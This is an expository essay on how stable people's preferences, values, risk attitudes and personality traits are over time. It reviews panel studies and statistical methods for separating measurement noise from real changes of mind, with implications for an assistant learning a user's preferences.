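Suppose an observer watches Eva work on spreadsheets for 30 evenings, and her scores vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The observer's estimate has a standard error of only 2/√30, or about 0.4, but it is about 3 points too high, because her average across the three tasks is 5. The observer would also put Finn at 2 and conclude that the two users differ enormously in their general taste for brevity. A month of travel planning would happen to give the correct average of 5 for both and suggest that they are alike. Neither month would show how each user's scores change from task to task.

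Observing Eva for three evenings, one on each task, would estimate her average with a standard error of about 1.2, which is rough but much better than being wrong by 3. Dividing the 30 evenings equally among the tasks brings the standard error back down to 0.4 and also measures her level in each task to within about 0.6.

The same reasoning works when a user has many kinds of task and the observer sees a random selection of them. With k kinds of task and N evenings divided equally among them, the error variance of the estimated average is:

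V_P/k + V_e/N

V_P is the variance of the person's lasting departures from her average, which is 6 for Eva. V_e is the variance from evening to evening within a task, which is 4. Thirty evenings on one kind of task give a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 when they are spread over six kinds. Watching one kind of task for a year barely reduces the 2.5-point error, because more evenings shrink only the V_e term.

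Long records from a single setting are common because they are convenient to collect. In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) followed 54 employees of an Italian research center for six weeks. The employees wore badges that detected face-to-face contact and answered questions about their behavior three times each working day. The researchers found that people's behavior changed along with whom they met, as an if-then account predicts. But they kept only reports from people who had been at the institute in the previous half hour, so the roughly 3,200 reports don't cover behavior at home.

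Variety also matters for detecting drift, because an average stays valid only while the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose Eva spends 80% of her evenings on spreadsheets this year and 10% on each of the other tasks. Her average is 7.1. Next year she changes jobs and spends 80% of her evenings on health questions, and the average falls to 2.9. An observer who tracks only the average would conclude that her preference had changed, although she responds to every task as she did before.

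### The price of a pattern

Patterns need far more data than averages, and Mischel names the cost of collecting such data as one reason psychologists were slow to study them. The camp results give an idea of how much is needed. If half a summer's record yields a correlation of .47 for verbal aggression, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching .8 would take about two and a quarter summers, or nearly 380 hours of observation per child. For friendly, helpful talk, at .19, it would take eight and a half summers. By then a seven-year-old would be a teenager, and few people would expect the pattern to have stayed the same.

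Every further distinction between situations also leaves less data for each situation. Bauditz and colleagues had 72,211 reports, but only about 45 per person. Their four kinds of company, four kinds of place and five kinds of activity make 80 combinations, so a typical participant could not have covered them all. When they tried to let the effects of these circumstances vary by person, many models failed to produce usable estimates, so the researchers had to use simpler ones.

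Some people may not have much of a pattern to find. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness in places such as the classroom and the library. The stability of the patterns averaged nearly .5 among students who considered themselves consistent and close to zero among those who considered themselves inconsistent. A pattern will also look unstable if the observer groups situations by features that mean nothing to the person.

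Whether a pattern is worth estimating depends on how much behavior differs between situations. Eva's levels on the three tasks are so far apart that separate estimates predict her behavior better than a single average after one evening on each. If her levels were 5.9, 5 and 4.1, with the same variation from evening to evening, the observer would need about five evenings on each task before separate estimates did better. Until then, the single average would be more accurate, even though the differences between tasks are real.

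## For how many months or years do preferences and values hold?

Watching a user on enough evenings, and on enough kinds of task, can show what she prefers now. Most of the evidence on how long that estimate will stay true comes from panel studies, which put the same questions to the same people years apart. The correlation between two rounds of answers nearly always falls as the interval grows, but a single low correlation is ambiguous. A correlation of .5 after ten years could mean that people changed a good deal, or that the questionnaire was so noisy that the correlation would have been .55 after a week.

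### Reading a falling curve

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, separate these possibilities by looking at many intervals at once. Their Meta-analytic Stability and Change model (MASC) gives the expected test-retest correlation after t years as

r(t) = rel × (change × (stabchᵗ − 1) + 1)

Reliability, rel, is the height of the curve at an interval of zero, when nobody has had time to change. The parameter change is the share of the reliable variance that comes from factors that can change. The parameter stabch is the correlation of those factors with themselves a year later, so a low value means they change quickly. As t grows, stabchᵗ shrinks toward zero and the curve levels off at rel × (1 − change), the contribution of factors that never change.

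Anusic and Schimmack attribute 83% of the reliable variance in personality traits to stable factors and 17% to changing ones. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, the changing share is between 42% and 56%. Yet life satisfaction was the steadiest response in Diener and Larsen's six-week study, with a corrected correlation of .99 between the two halves. Extrapolating from those six weeks would have wrongly predicted that life satisfaction stays stable for longer than personality.

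Reliability has a narrower meaning here than in the brevity example, where a tired evening counted as a real difference between people. The rounds of a panel survey are usually months or years apart, so a mood that fades in a few days is gone before the next one, and the model counts both the mood and slips as unreliability. Anusic and Schimmack explain the low reliability of mood questionnaires this way.

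### Willingness to take risks

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, applied the model to risk preference. They gathered 33 panels with 579,114 respondents and sorted the 358 measures into three kinds. In the first, people say how willing they are to take risks. In the second, they report how often they do risky things, such as how many drinks they had last week. The third consists of choice tasks, in which people pick between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that earns more money with each pump until it bursts.

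The estimated reliability was .61 for stated willingness, .60 for reported frequency and .25 for choice tasks. Within reported frequency, it ranged from .91 for smoking to .18 for ethical risks. The three kinds of measure looked broadly similar in how much of their reliable variance changed and how fast, so the curve for choice tasks is low mainly because their reliability is low.

Accurate tasks would give a similarly low correlation after a year if the preference were changing fast. The first two rows below use the estimated reliabilities of .61 and .25, with invented values for the rest (change = .5, stabch = .8). The third row shows an imaginary measure that has little error (rel = .9) and tracks a preference that changes quickly (change = .8, stabch = .1).

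| Measure | Two weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | .61 | .55 | .34 |
| Choice task | .25 | .23 | .14 |
| Accurate measure of a fickle preference | .84 | .25 | .18 |

The last two rows are nearly the same after a year and differ clearly only at the two-week retest. The clearest test is therefore to repeat the choices within days, as researchers have done with moral choices and everyday preferences.

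The evidence over longer intervals already favors poor measurement over rapid change in risk preference as the explanation. In *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025) report six-month correlations of .29 to .63 for eight choice tasks, and the higher ones would be hard to explain if risk preference changed every few weeks. Bagaïni and colleagues also give good reasons to expect noise. They point out that laboratory tasks are highly structured and may overpower people's own tendencies, that skill with numbers affects the results, and that a reliable score needs many trials. By contrast, someone answering a general question about risk can draw on years of remembered episodes.

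These results are hard to reconcile with the view that choices are the best evidence of preferences. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because people can say they love risk without taking any. But most of the stated-willingness measures consist of a single question, and they still do better than the tasks, most of which have several trials. Engineers who infer preferences from choices should worry about this too, since a few dozen comparisons made in one sitting resemble a lottery task more than a record of someone's habits. The smoking result suggests that behavior can be excellent evidence when a person does it every day, although the researchers relied on people's reports of what they did.

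The measures also correlate weakly with one another, at .17 on average across all pairs. Statements of willingness correlated at .41 among themselves, but measures of different kinds correlated at only about .1 or less. Noise can lower correlations, and the usual correction, which Zhu and colleagues set out, divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For stated willingness and choice tasks, .1/√(.61 × .25) is about .26, so even error-free versions of the two would seem to measure largely different things.

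### Is only the self-image stable?

Someone who prefers to measure preferences by choices can reply that self-reports are steady because self-image is steady. A man who thinks of himself as a daredevil may report the same appetite for risk at 30 and at 50, even though he gave up riding motorcycles long ago.

In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) studied what people think about when they rate their own willingness to take risks. They asked 3,493 people in Germany to give a rating from 0 to 10 and then explain what they had been thinking of. Investments, relationships, traffic and careers came up most often. Among those who named a recognizable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken, and only 2% described one they had avoided. Other people who read the explanations could guess the ratings to some extent, with a correlation of .27.

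Self-image therefore rests partly on real decisions that had consequences. But memory could also keep it from changing. Of those asked about it, 70% said they had been thinking of the past, and a person can base the same answer on the same business venture for decades. The low correlation between stated willingness and reported frequency also lends the objection some support. Researchers disagree about how well the general question predicts behavior. Luo, Reich and Mußhoff (2023), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, cite evidence that it is the best all-round predictor of risky behavior, while *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) reports the opposite in its title. On current findings, a stable answer to "are you a risk-taker?" is better evidence of how people see themselves than of what they will do next.

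Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, combined 39 measures from the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, which Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2020), in *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, describe as a study of 1,507 people. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, R, which represents what the measures have in common, and seven narrower factors for areas such as health, traffic and lotteries. According to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, R had a six-month test-retest correlation of .85 in a subsample of 106 people. The correlations for the eight choice tasks were all much lower.

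Much of this advantage probably comes from averaging. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging a task's results over nine well-separated sessions would raise its retest correlation from .4 to .85. But R doesn't show that the tasks measure a stable preference. Zhu and colleagues report that the tasks in this study correlated at less than .10 with one another and less than .06 with the questionnaires. The stable factor seems to reflect mainly what people say about themselves across many questions.

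### Values, patience, generosity and personality

Psychologists who study values mostly use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten broad aims in a circle. Neighbors such as power and achievement tend to go together, and opposites such as security and stimulation tend to conflict. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people about nine of these aims seven times over twelve years.

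The contrast between questions and tasks reappears for patience and generosity. *Stability of experimental and survey measures of risk, time, and social preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) followed people in Paraguay for almost a decade. Answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but experimental measures of risk preference, patience and generosity were not. In the Dutch study, benevolence, the value closest to generosity, was about as stable as the other values. That result reflects how steadily people care about being kind, which may differ from how steadily they give money away.

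The longest records are of personality, and most of them concern the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* covers six years. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) analyzes a three-wave survey of American adults, with about ten years between waves, and *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) covers 50 years.

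| Measure | Interval | Test-retest correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risk factor | 6 months | .85 | *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* |
| Eight choice tasks on risk | 6 months | .29 to .63 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Nine values, average | 1 to 3 years | .53 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Nine values, average | 12 years | .44 | Leijen and colleagues |
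| Benevolence | 12 years | .45 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Big Five, medical students | about 3 years | .68 to .69 | *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* |
| Big Five, medical students | about 6 years | .56 | *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* |
| Big Five, American adults | about 10 years | .78 to .90 | Replication Index |
| Big Five, American adults | about 20 years | .72 to .85 | Replication Index |
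| Personality traits, average | 50 years | .23 (.31 corrected for error) | *Sixteen going on sixty six* |

The figures for American adults come from a statistical model that removes some of the error in individual questions, while the figures for values include all of it, so this table is not a ranking.

In the Dutch data, the average correlation for values was .54 over one year and about .53 over three, so two more years made almost no difference. A curve that starts at .56 and falls by 1.9% a year fits these figures and the .44 after twelve years to within .01. If that curve is right, most of the gap between .54 and a perfect correlation was present from the start, and an error-free measure of values would correlate with itself at about .79 over twelve years. James Conley's 1984 estimate for personality traits was nearly the same, a loss of 2% a year after correcting for error. At that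 rate, the corrected correlation takes eleven years to fall to .8.

Conley's curve keeps falling toward zero, whereas the MASC curve eventually levels off. Ulrich Schimmack, one of the two people who proposed MASC, later found evidence against it in the American survey. The model implied that changing factors reach their full effect quickly in older adults, so correlations over 20 years should equal those over ten. But they were lower for all five traits. For neuroticism, the two ten-year correlations were .78 and .80, and the 20-year correlation was .72. Schimmack concluded that the model overstates how much of personality never changes, though he added that three waves are too few to test the alternative.

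After 50 years, a loss of 2% a year leaves a corrected correlation of .36, while a curve that levels off at the stable share of 83% can't fall below .83. The observed correlation of .31 is much closer to .36. However, the participants were teenagers at the start, so this isn't a fair test of the model for adults.

### Age

Roberts and DelVecchio's meta-analysis *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000) estimated test-retest correlations over 6.7 years for people of different ages. The correlation rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, then reached a plateau of about .74 between 50 and 70. *Personality stability and change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, also found a rise in early life but found that the plateau began in young adulthood.

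Stability may decline again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) compared stability over four, eight and twelve years in 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans. Stability clearly fell after age 50 among the Australians, while the German results were more mixed but also suggested a decline. Changes in health accounted for the decline. People in poor health are more likely to miss later waves, so a study that drops anyone with missing answers can overlook the decline. This may be one reason some studies find a plateau instead.

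Values show a similar pattern. Over twelve years, the average correlation in the Dutch study was .34 for Millennials, the youngest group, .47 for baby boomers and .40 for the generation before them. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were 21 on average in 1990. For conservation values, such as security and tradition, the correlation between successive waves rose from .46 at the start to .72 by the time participants were in their forties.

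Bagaïni and colleagues found that stated willingness to take risks was also most stable in middle age, as were reports of smoking, drinking and drug use. The stability of results on choice tasks did not vary noticeably with age, as we would expect if noise hides most of the lasting differences between people. These results mean that an assistant should trust a two-year-old record of a user's values less if she is 20 than if she is 50.

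### Keeping one's rank and staying the same

All these correlations measure how people rank relative to one another, so they can stay high while everyone changes. Personality does change considerably over a lifetime. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 166,971 people from eight panels to estimate average trait levels at each age from 15 to 90. Average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, neuroticism was 0.40 lower, and conscientiousness was 0.48 higher. Conscientiousness also rose and fell between those ages, and its yearly changes in both directions added up to 1.91 standard deviations.

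Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much they thought various characteristics change over life. Respondents rated the Big Five personality traits among the most stable. In the panel data, however, these traits changed about as much as self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more.

Some shifts are much faster. The medical students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years.

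Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ordered the nine values in 2008 and in 2020, which matters more to an assistant. The average correlation between the two orderings was .61 and the median .70, but for a quarter of people it was .47 or less, and a few had almost reversed their priorities.

Even .61 probably overstates how stable an individual's values are. Nearly everyone ranks benevolence above power, so two strangers' lists would also tend to agree. In the 50-year personality study, removing what was typical of people in general lowered the average correlation between a person's trait profiles at the two ages from .37 to .17. An assistant that assumed a user had the average person's values would get part of the .61 without learning anything about her.

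### Sudden changes

A retest curve averages over thousands of people, so a smooth decline may hide a few large changes. Studies of disasters can show such changes more directly, because researchers know when the disaster happened. Luo and colleagues review these studies and find little agreement, even about whether disasters make people more or less cautious. In one study of the pandemic, people's lottery choices became less risk-averse, but they described themselves as more risk-averse than before.

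The studies also differ in how long the effects last. French students became less risk-averse during a lockdown but had returned to their earlier level four months after it. In Japan, a similar shift after the 2011 earthquake was still present five years later. People evacuated from Hurricane Katrina were more tolerant of risk soon after the storm, but moderately more risk-averse a year later. Luo and colleagues' own study compared rural Thai households' answers from 2019 with answers from about five months after the first national lockdown. They found no considerable change overall, although people who worked outside agriculture had become less willing to take risks.

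The French students were in a long-lasting but temporary state, while the Japanese result looks like drift. The two would have been hard to tell apart in the first month. A panel survey repeated every five years could have missed the French episode, and an assistant that relearned its users' preferences every week would have recorded it as a lasting change.

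## When someone chooses differently, is it noise or a change of mind?

Suppose the evening user, after months of short answers, asks for a long one. If the request came from a slip or an unusual mood, the assistant's old estimate of her preference is still right. If she has changed her mind, replies based on that estimate will keep disappointing her. Comparing one old choice with one new choice can't show which explanation is correct.

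The same problem arises with thousands of people. If a large group's answers to the same question a year apart correlate at .60, the cause may be noise, change or both, and researchers can't tell how much each contributed from that correlation alone. For example, a reliability of .80 and a correlation of .75 between people's true preferences in the two years would produce it, since .80 × .75 = .60.

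### A third measurement

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third round of answers can separate the two, under certain assumptions. Noise lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same factor, however far apart they are, while change accumulates. Call the reliability rel, and call the correlation between people's true scores in two successive rounds the stability, s. Then:

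r12 = rel × s12

r23 = rel × s23

r13 = rel × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

rel = r12 × r23 / r13

If neighboring rounds correlate at .60 and the first and third at .50, the reliability is .36/.50 = .72 and the stability is .60/.72, or about .83 per interval. If the first and third rounds had also correlated at .60, the formula would give a reliability of .60 and a stability of 1, so the low correlations would be due entirely to noise. If the first and third had correlated at only .36, the reliability would be 1 and the low correlations would be due entirely to change.

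*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) lists the assumptions behind the formula. A person's true score in the third round may depend on her true score in the second, but not directly on her score in the first. Errors in one round are unrelated to errors in another and to the true scores. Reliability is also assumed to be the same in every round, but if it isn't, the formula still gives the reliability of the middle round.

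They applied the method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which asked the same American adults these questions in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was .92 for facts such as education, .71 for beliefs and values, and .66 for attitudes. Very few beliefs and values had a stability below .80 over two years, so most were more stable than they were reliable. When someone's answer to one of these questions changed, it was usually more because of noise than a change of mind. Some of the facts can't change, such as a person's birth month, and their estimated stability was close to 1, as it should be.

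### Where the method fails

One question was about how much confidence people had in those running the executive branch of the federal government. Its estimated reliability was 10, although reliability can't exceed 1. Barack Obama had won the presidency between the second and third rounds, and answers from 2006 barely correlated with answers from 2010. The formula divides by that correlation, so the estimate was very large.

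A false assumption more often produces a believable number than an impossible one that would warn the researcher. Coenders Gallart, Saris and colleagues (1999), in *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, found that even minor departures from the assumed process of change can bias the estimate badly, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the example above, if chance had moved the correlation between the first and third rounds from .50 to .45, the estimated reliability would have been .80. At .55 it would have been .65.

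Heise's formula also assumes that all of a person's underlying preference can eventually change. Anusic and Schimmack's model, in which part of a preference never changes, can produce the same correlations of .60, .60 and .50. It does so with a reliability of .80 if half of the reliable variance is permanent and the other half correlates at .5 with itself from one round to the next. The two models would still be hard to tell apart after a fourth round, because the correlation between the first and fourth rounds would be .42 under Heise's model and .45 under the other. After ten intervals, the correlations with the first round would be .12 and .40. Researchers can therefore use three rounds to estimate how noisy the answers are only if they already know what kind of change to expect.

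A model can fit the data well and still overestimate the noise in them. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used an index of scientific papers to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. Four rounds of data are enough to test a model's fit as well as estimate reliability, and the fit was excellent. But the estimated reliability was only about .64, which would mean that errors in the index made up more than a third of the variance in the counts. The researchers found that hard to believe, so they counted one year's articles again from a second, independent index. A model that used both counts gave a reliability of about .94.

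The missing piece was real but temporary variation. A chemist may publish five articles one year and two the next, although her general tendency to publish has hardly changed. The index counts both years correctly, but Heise's model treats the difference as error because it doesn't carry over into later years. Hargens and colleagues concluded that the index's reliability is about .94 for measuring how much a chemist published in a given year and about .64 for measuring her lasting tendency to publish. Another model, in which the two indexes make the same mistakes, fitted the data exactly as well, but they preferred their own because two separate organizations had no obvious way to make such similar errors.

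Someone who wants to know only a person's lasting preference can safely treat temporary states as noise, but an assistant also has to respond to the person's state tonight. Distinguishing a state from noise requires a second measurement while the state lasts, which the chemists got from the second index.

### Who should get the kidney?

Heise's formula describes groups, so to judge whether a particular person has changed her mind, researchers need many choices from her, including some she makes more than once. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues collected such choices by showing people pairs of hypothetical patients and asking which of the two should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of child dependents and past violent crimes.

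Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognize them. Seven of the eight features favored the same patient in the two easiest of these six, while four favored each patient in the two hardest.

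Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on the hard ones. Because the usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often, someone who tossed a coin would depart from it only about 38% of the time over ten presentations, or 34% over six. A departure rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from coin tosses.

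The researchers argue that this instability is more than random noise, because it was greater on comparisons people found difficult, among people who considered more features and, to a modest extent, when people took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because someone with a fixed preference who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model also switches more when two options are close. She picks her less preferred patient 6% of the time when the difference in reward is 2.75, and 20% of the time when it is 1.39.

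The timing of switches can help distinguish noise from a change of mind. Noise should make people switch choices as often within a 22-minute session as between sessions a week apart, whereas a change of mind should mostly show up between sessions. The response stability score combines repeats within and between sessions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The second measure, model stability, comes closer to separating noise from a change of mind. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the patients' features. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (.85 − .50)/(1 − .50) = .70. Some disagreement is inevitable, since 60 noisy choices are too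 few to estimate the weights on eight features exactly. This noise should be equally large whatever the time between sessions, but agreement fell as the gap grew, with a rank correlation of −.12. The decline is statistically clear but small, so over two weeks most of the disagreement between models had little to do with the passage of time.

The researchers then split people at the median on each measure and looked at how the fitted models changed over the sessions.

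| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simpler models that relied more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simpler models as well, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many features in use throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large shifts in the weight given to each feature |

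People whose models became simpler may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, and that choices alone can't show which it was. The large shifts in the last group may reflect real reconsideration or erratic answering. Those people answered faster than the third group, which suggests less deliberation. The researchers report that the shifts grew strongly over the sessions, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can't go down.

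Unstable people were also harder to predict. For models each trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Neither gap shows whether the instability came from noise or changes of mind, since both make a person harder to predict.

But the researchers also trained a model on one session at a time and tested it on later sessions. In the last group, errors increased significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth fell just short of statistical significance. Noise alone wouldn't produce that increase. These people's choices seem to have drifted within days, although the study doesn't show whether their moral views changed or only their way of getting through the task. The participants were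 also laypeople making hypothetical decisions about a subject most of them had probably never thought about.

### Ratings before and after an event

A change of mind is more believable when something has happened that could explain it. *HorizonBench* therefore tracked both events and preferences in a survey used to decide how often the benchmark's simulated users should change their preferences. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as tastes in food and attitudes to risk, from 1 to 7. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

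The researchers counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5% of 470 events did so, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The share depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum movement in two to five of six ratings | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
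| 4 points | 6.6% |

These figures would be much more informative alongside the rate for two weeks in which no event took place. The paper's appendix doesn't give that rate, but the researchers could calculate one from their data. Some participants' planned events fell through or were delayed, and these participants had also chosen six preferences and rated them twice, but the researchers left these cases out of the estimate. Participants also rated the 52 general preferences at every survey, whether or not an event had taken place.

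As a rough calculation, if 13% of individual ratings moved three points or more by chance, independently of one another, two or more of the six would do so about 17.5% of the time. Ignoring the ends of the scale, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of just under 1.2 points per rating would produce that 13% rate. With a standard deviation of 0.9, two or more of the six ratings would move that far only about 3% of the time.

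However, if noise explained the whole 17.5%, we would also expect about 70% of events to pass the two-point threshold, and only 45.7% did. Large movements seem to have been concentrated in particular events or people. This could be because some events really changed several preferences at once, or because a minority of participants were careless.

The 17.5% therefore measures how often ratings move a lot around a planned event, and the share of events that change preferences could be much lower. A two-week comparison also can't show whether the changes lasted, although participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys. Nearly all of them were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may be more practiced at rating things than most people. The study covered only planned events, which leaves out layoffs, diagnoses and most other shocks that might change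 someone's priorities.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

So far, noise has meant a departure from a preference the person already has, but some psychologists doubt that such a preference exists. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that the preference they form depends on how the question is put. His best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Neither answer has to be a mistake, because people give this pair of answers much more often than the opposite pair.

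Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that people can form preferences from an arbitrary starting point and then stick to them. They asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for the 20% with the lowest. Yet students with high and low digits mostly agreed on which products were worth more. In later experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to unpleasant sounds. The first price they had considered still influenced their answers after they had heard the sounds several times.

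These results are a problem for anyone who relies on retesting. A student who remembers offering $56 will probably offer something similar next week, so her answers will have a high test-retest correlation even though a random number produced the first one. Researchers can expose this by measuring the same preference in another way, but not by repeating the question. The weak correlations between different measures of risk preference are partly what we would expect if Slovic is right.

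Philip Converse (1964) studied the political opinions of Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business were weakly correlated, and the correlation was about as weak over two years as over four. From these correlations, Heise's formula would give almost perfect stability and very low reliability. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that everyone else answered almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people might have stable opinions but find the questions vague.

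Three rounds of answers aren't always enough to distinguish Converse's account from Achen's. Suppose people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, and the correlation between any two rounds is .30. Converse's account could explain this if 30% of people always gave the same answer and the other 70% tossed a coin. Achen's could explain it if each person leaned toward yes or no and gave that answer about 77% of the time. Either way, 47.5% of people would give the same answer in all three rounds, and every other pattern of answers would be equally common under both accounts. After ten rounds the difference would be obvious, because 30% of people would have given the same answer every time on Converse's account and only 8% on Achen's. Panel studies rarely repeat a question ten times, but an assistant might see the same choice that often in a month.

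Economists have mostly started from the opposite assumption. George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and alike across people. As Luo and colleagues summarize the argument, changes in prices, incomes and other circumstances can explain differences in what people consume, even if their preferences stay the same. Those circumstances can include experience. Someone who listens to more and more classical music may get more out of each concert without any change in their underlying taste. This gives researchers a reason to look for another cause before concluding that tastes have changed. But the proposal is hard to refute, since a defender can always suggest another circumstance that nobody measured.

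Charles Plott's 1996 discovered preference hypothesis is easier to test. Plott accepted that people facing an unfamiliar choice may be impulsive and inconsistent, but he argued that they have an underlying preference and discover it through practice, feedback and real stakes.

These views make different predictions about what happens when someone faces the same choice repeatedly:

| View | Same question again | Same choice in another form | Practice |
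|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed preferences (Slovic; Ariely and colleagues) | Similar answer, especially if she remembers the first | Answer shifts in a predictable direction | Doesn't remove the influence of an arbitrary start |
| No real opinion (Converse) | Close to random for most people, at any interval | Close to random | Helps only if she forms an opinion |
| Stable tastes (Stigler and Becker) | Same answer in the same circumstances | Same answer | Changes what she gets from an option, but not her taste |
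| Discovered preferences (Plott) | Inconsistent at first | Forms disagree at first, then converge | Makes answers settle on her real preference |

The kidney study fits more than one row. Half the participants simplified their decisions as they went along, which is what Plott would expect of people discovering what they care about. Slovic could reply that they were settling on a rule for answering, and that a different set of features in the first session might have led them to a different rule. Researchers could test this by starting different people with different comparisons and checking whether their choices eventually converge.

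One view doesn't have to hold for every preference. In Hout and Hastings's data, most answers about abortion and adult sexual behavior had reliabilities of .76 to .90, but the figure was only .45 for whether hard work or luck matters more for getting ahead. Many people have probably thought about abortion and sex long before an interviewer calls, but may work out an answer about work and luck on the spot. Unfamiliarity can't explain all the low figures, though. Americans have argued about race for decades, yet questions about it were among the least reliable, with a median of .49. Hout and Hastings suspect either that these questions are poor or that Obama's candidacy changed what they meant to people.

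### Do changed answers stay changed?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked whether a person's answer, once changed, stays changed, a narrower question that repeated surveys can answer. Under what they call active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change carries forward. Under settled dispositions, each person has a baseline, and departures from it are temporary. They object that Heise's method assumes active updating from the start.

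The two accounts differ in how to predict a third answer. If people update, the second answer contains everything useful and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally good clues to the baseline, so the best guess uses their average. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected y3 = α + φβ × y2 + (1 − φ)β × y1

where y1, y2 and y3 are a person's answers in the three rounds, and α is a constant. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. It should be .5 for settled dispositions and approach 1 for error-free updating. With the correlations of .60, .60 and .50 from the earlier example, φ is about .68, which indicates some lasting change.

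They applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior from three GSS panels, each of which interviewed the same people three times over four years. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. Lasting change was more common among younger adults, on prominent issues such as gay rights, and in public behavior such as going to church.

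Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the third. Counting each question in each panel as a separate case, they found that settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring, since a person who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

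A person can have a settled disposition without having a firm opinion. Someone who has never thought about a subject and answers at random each time still has a baseline to which she returns, so Converse's coin-tossers would count as settled. For such a question φ is little help, and the useful number is β, which would be close to zero.

The method is also biased toward finding settled dispositions. Measurement error looks like a temporary departure, so it pulls φ toward .5. The constant absorbs any change that everyone shares. Slow change is also hard to detect in four years. If the true scores lose 2% of their correlation each year, as Conley estimated for personality, and the reliability is .7, then φ over two-year intervals is only about .55. A modest survey could easily miss so small a departure from .5, even though the corrected correlation would fall to about .55 after 30 years.

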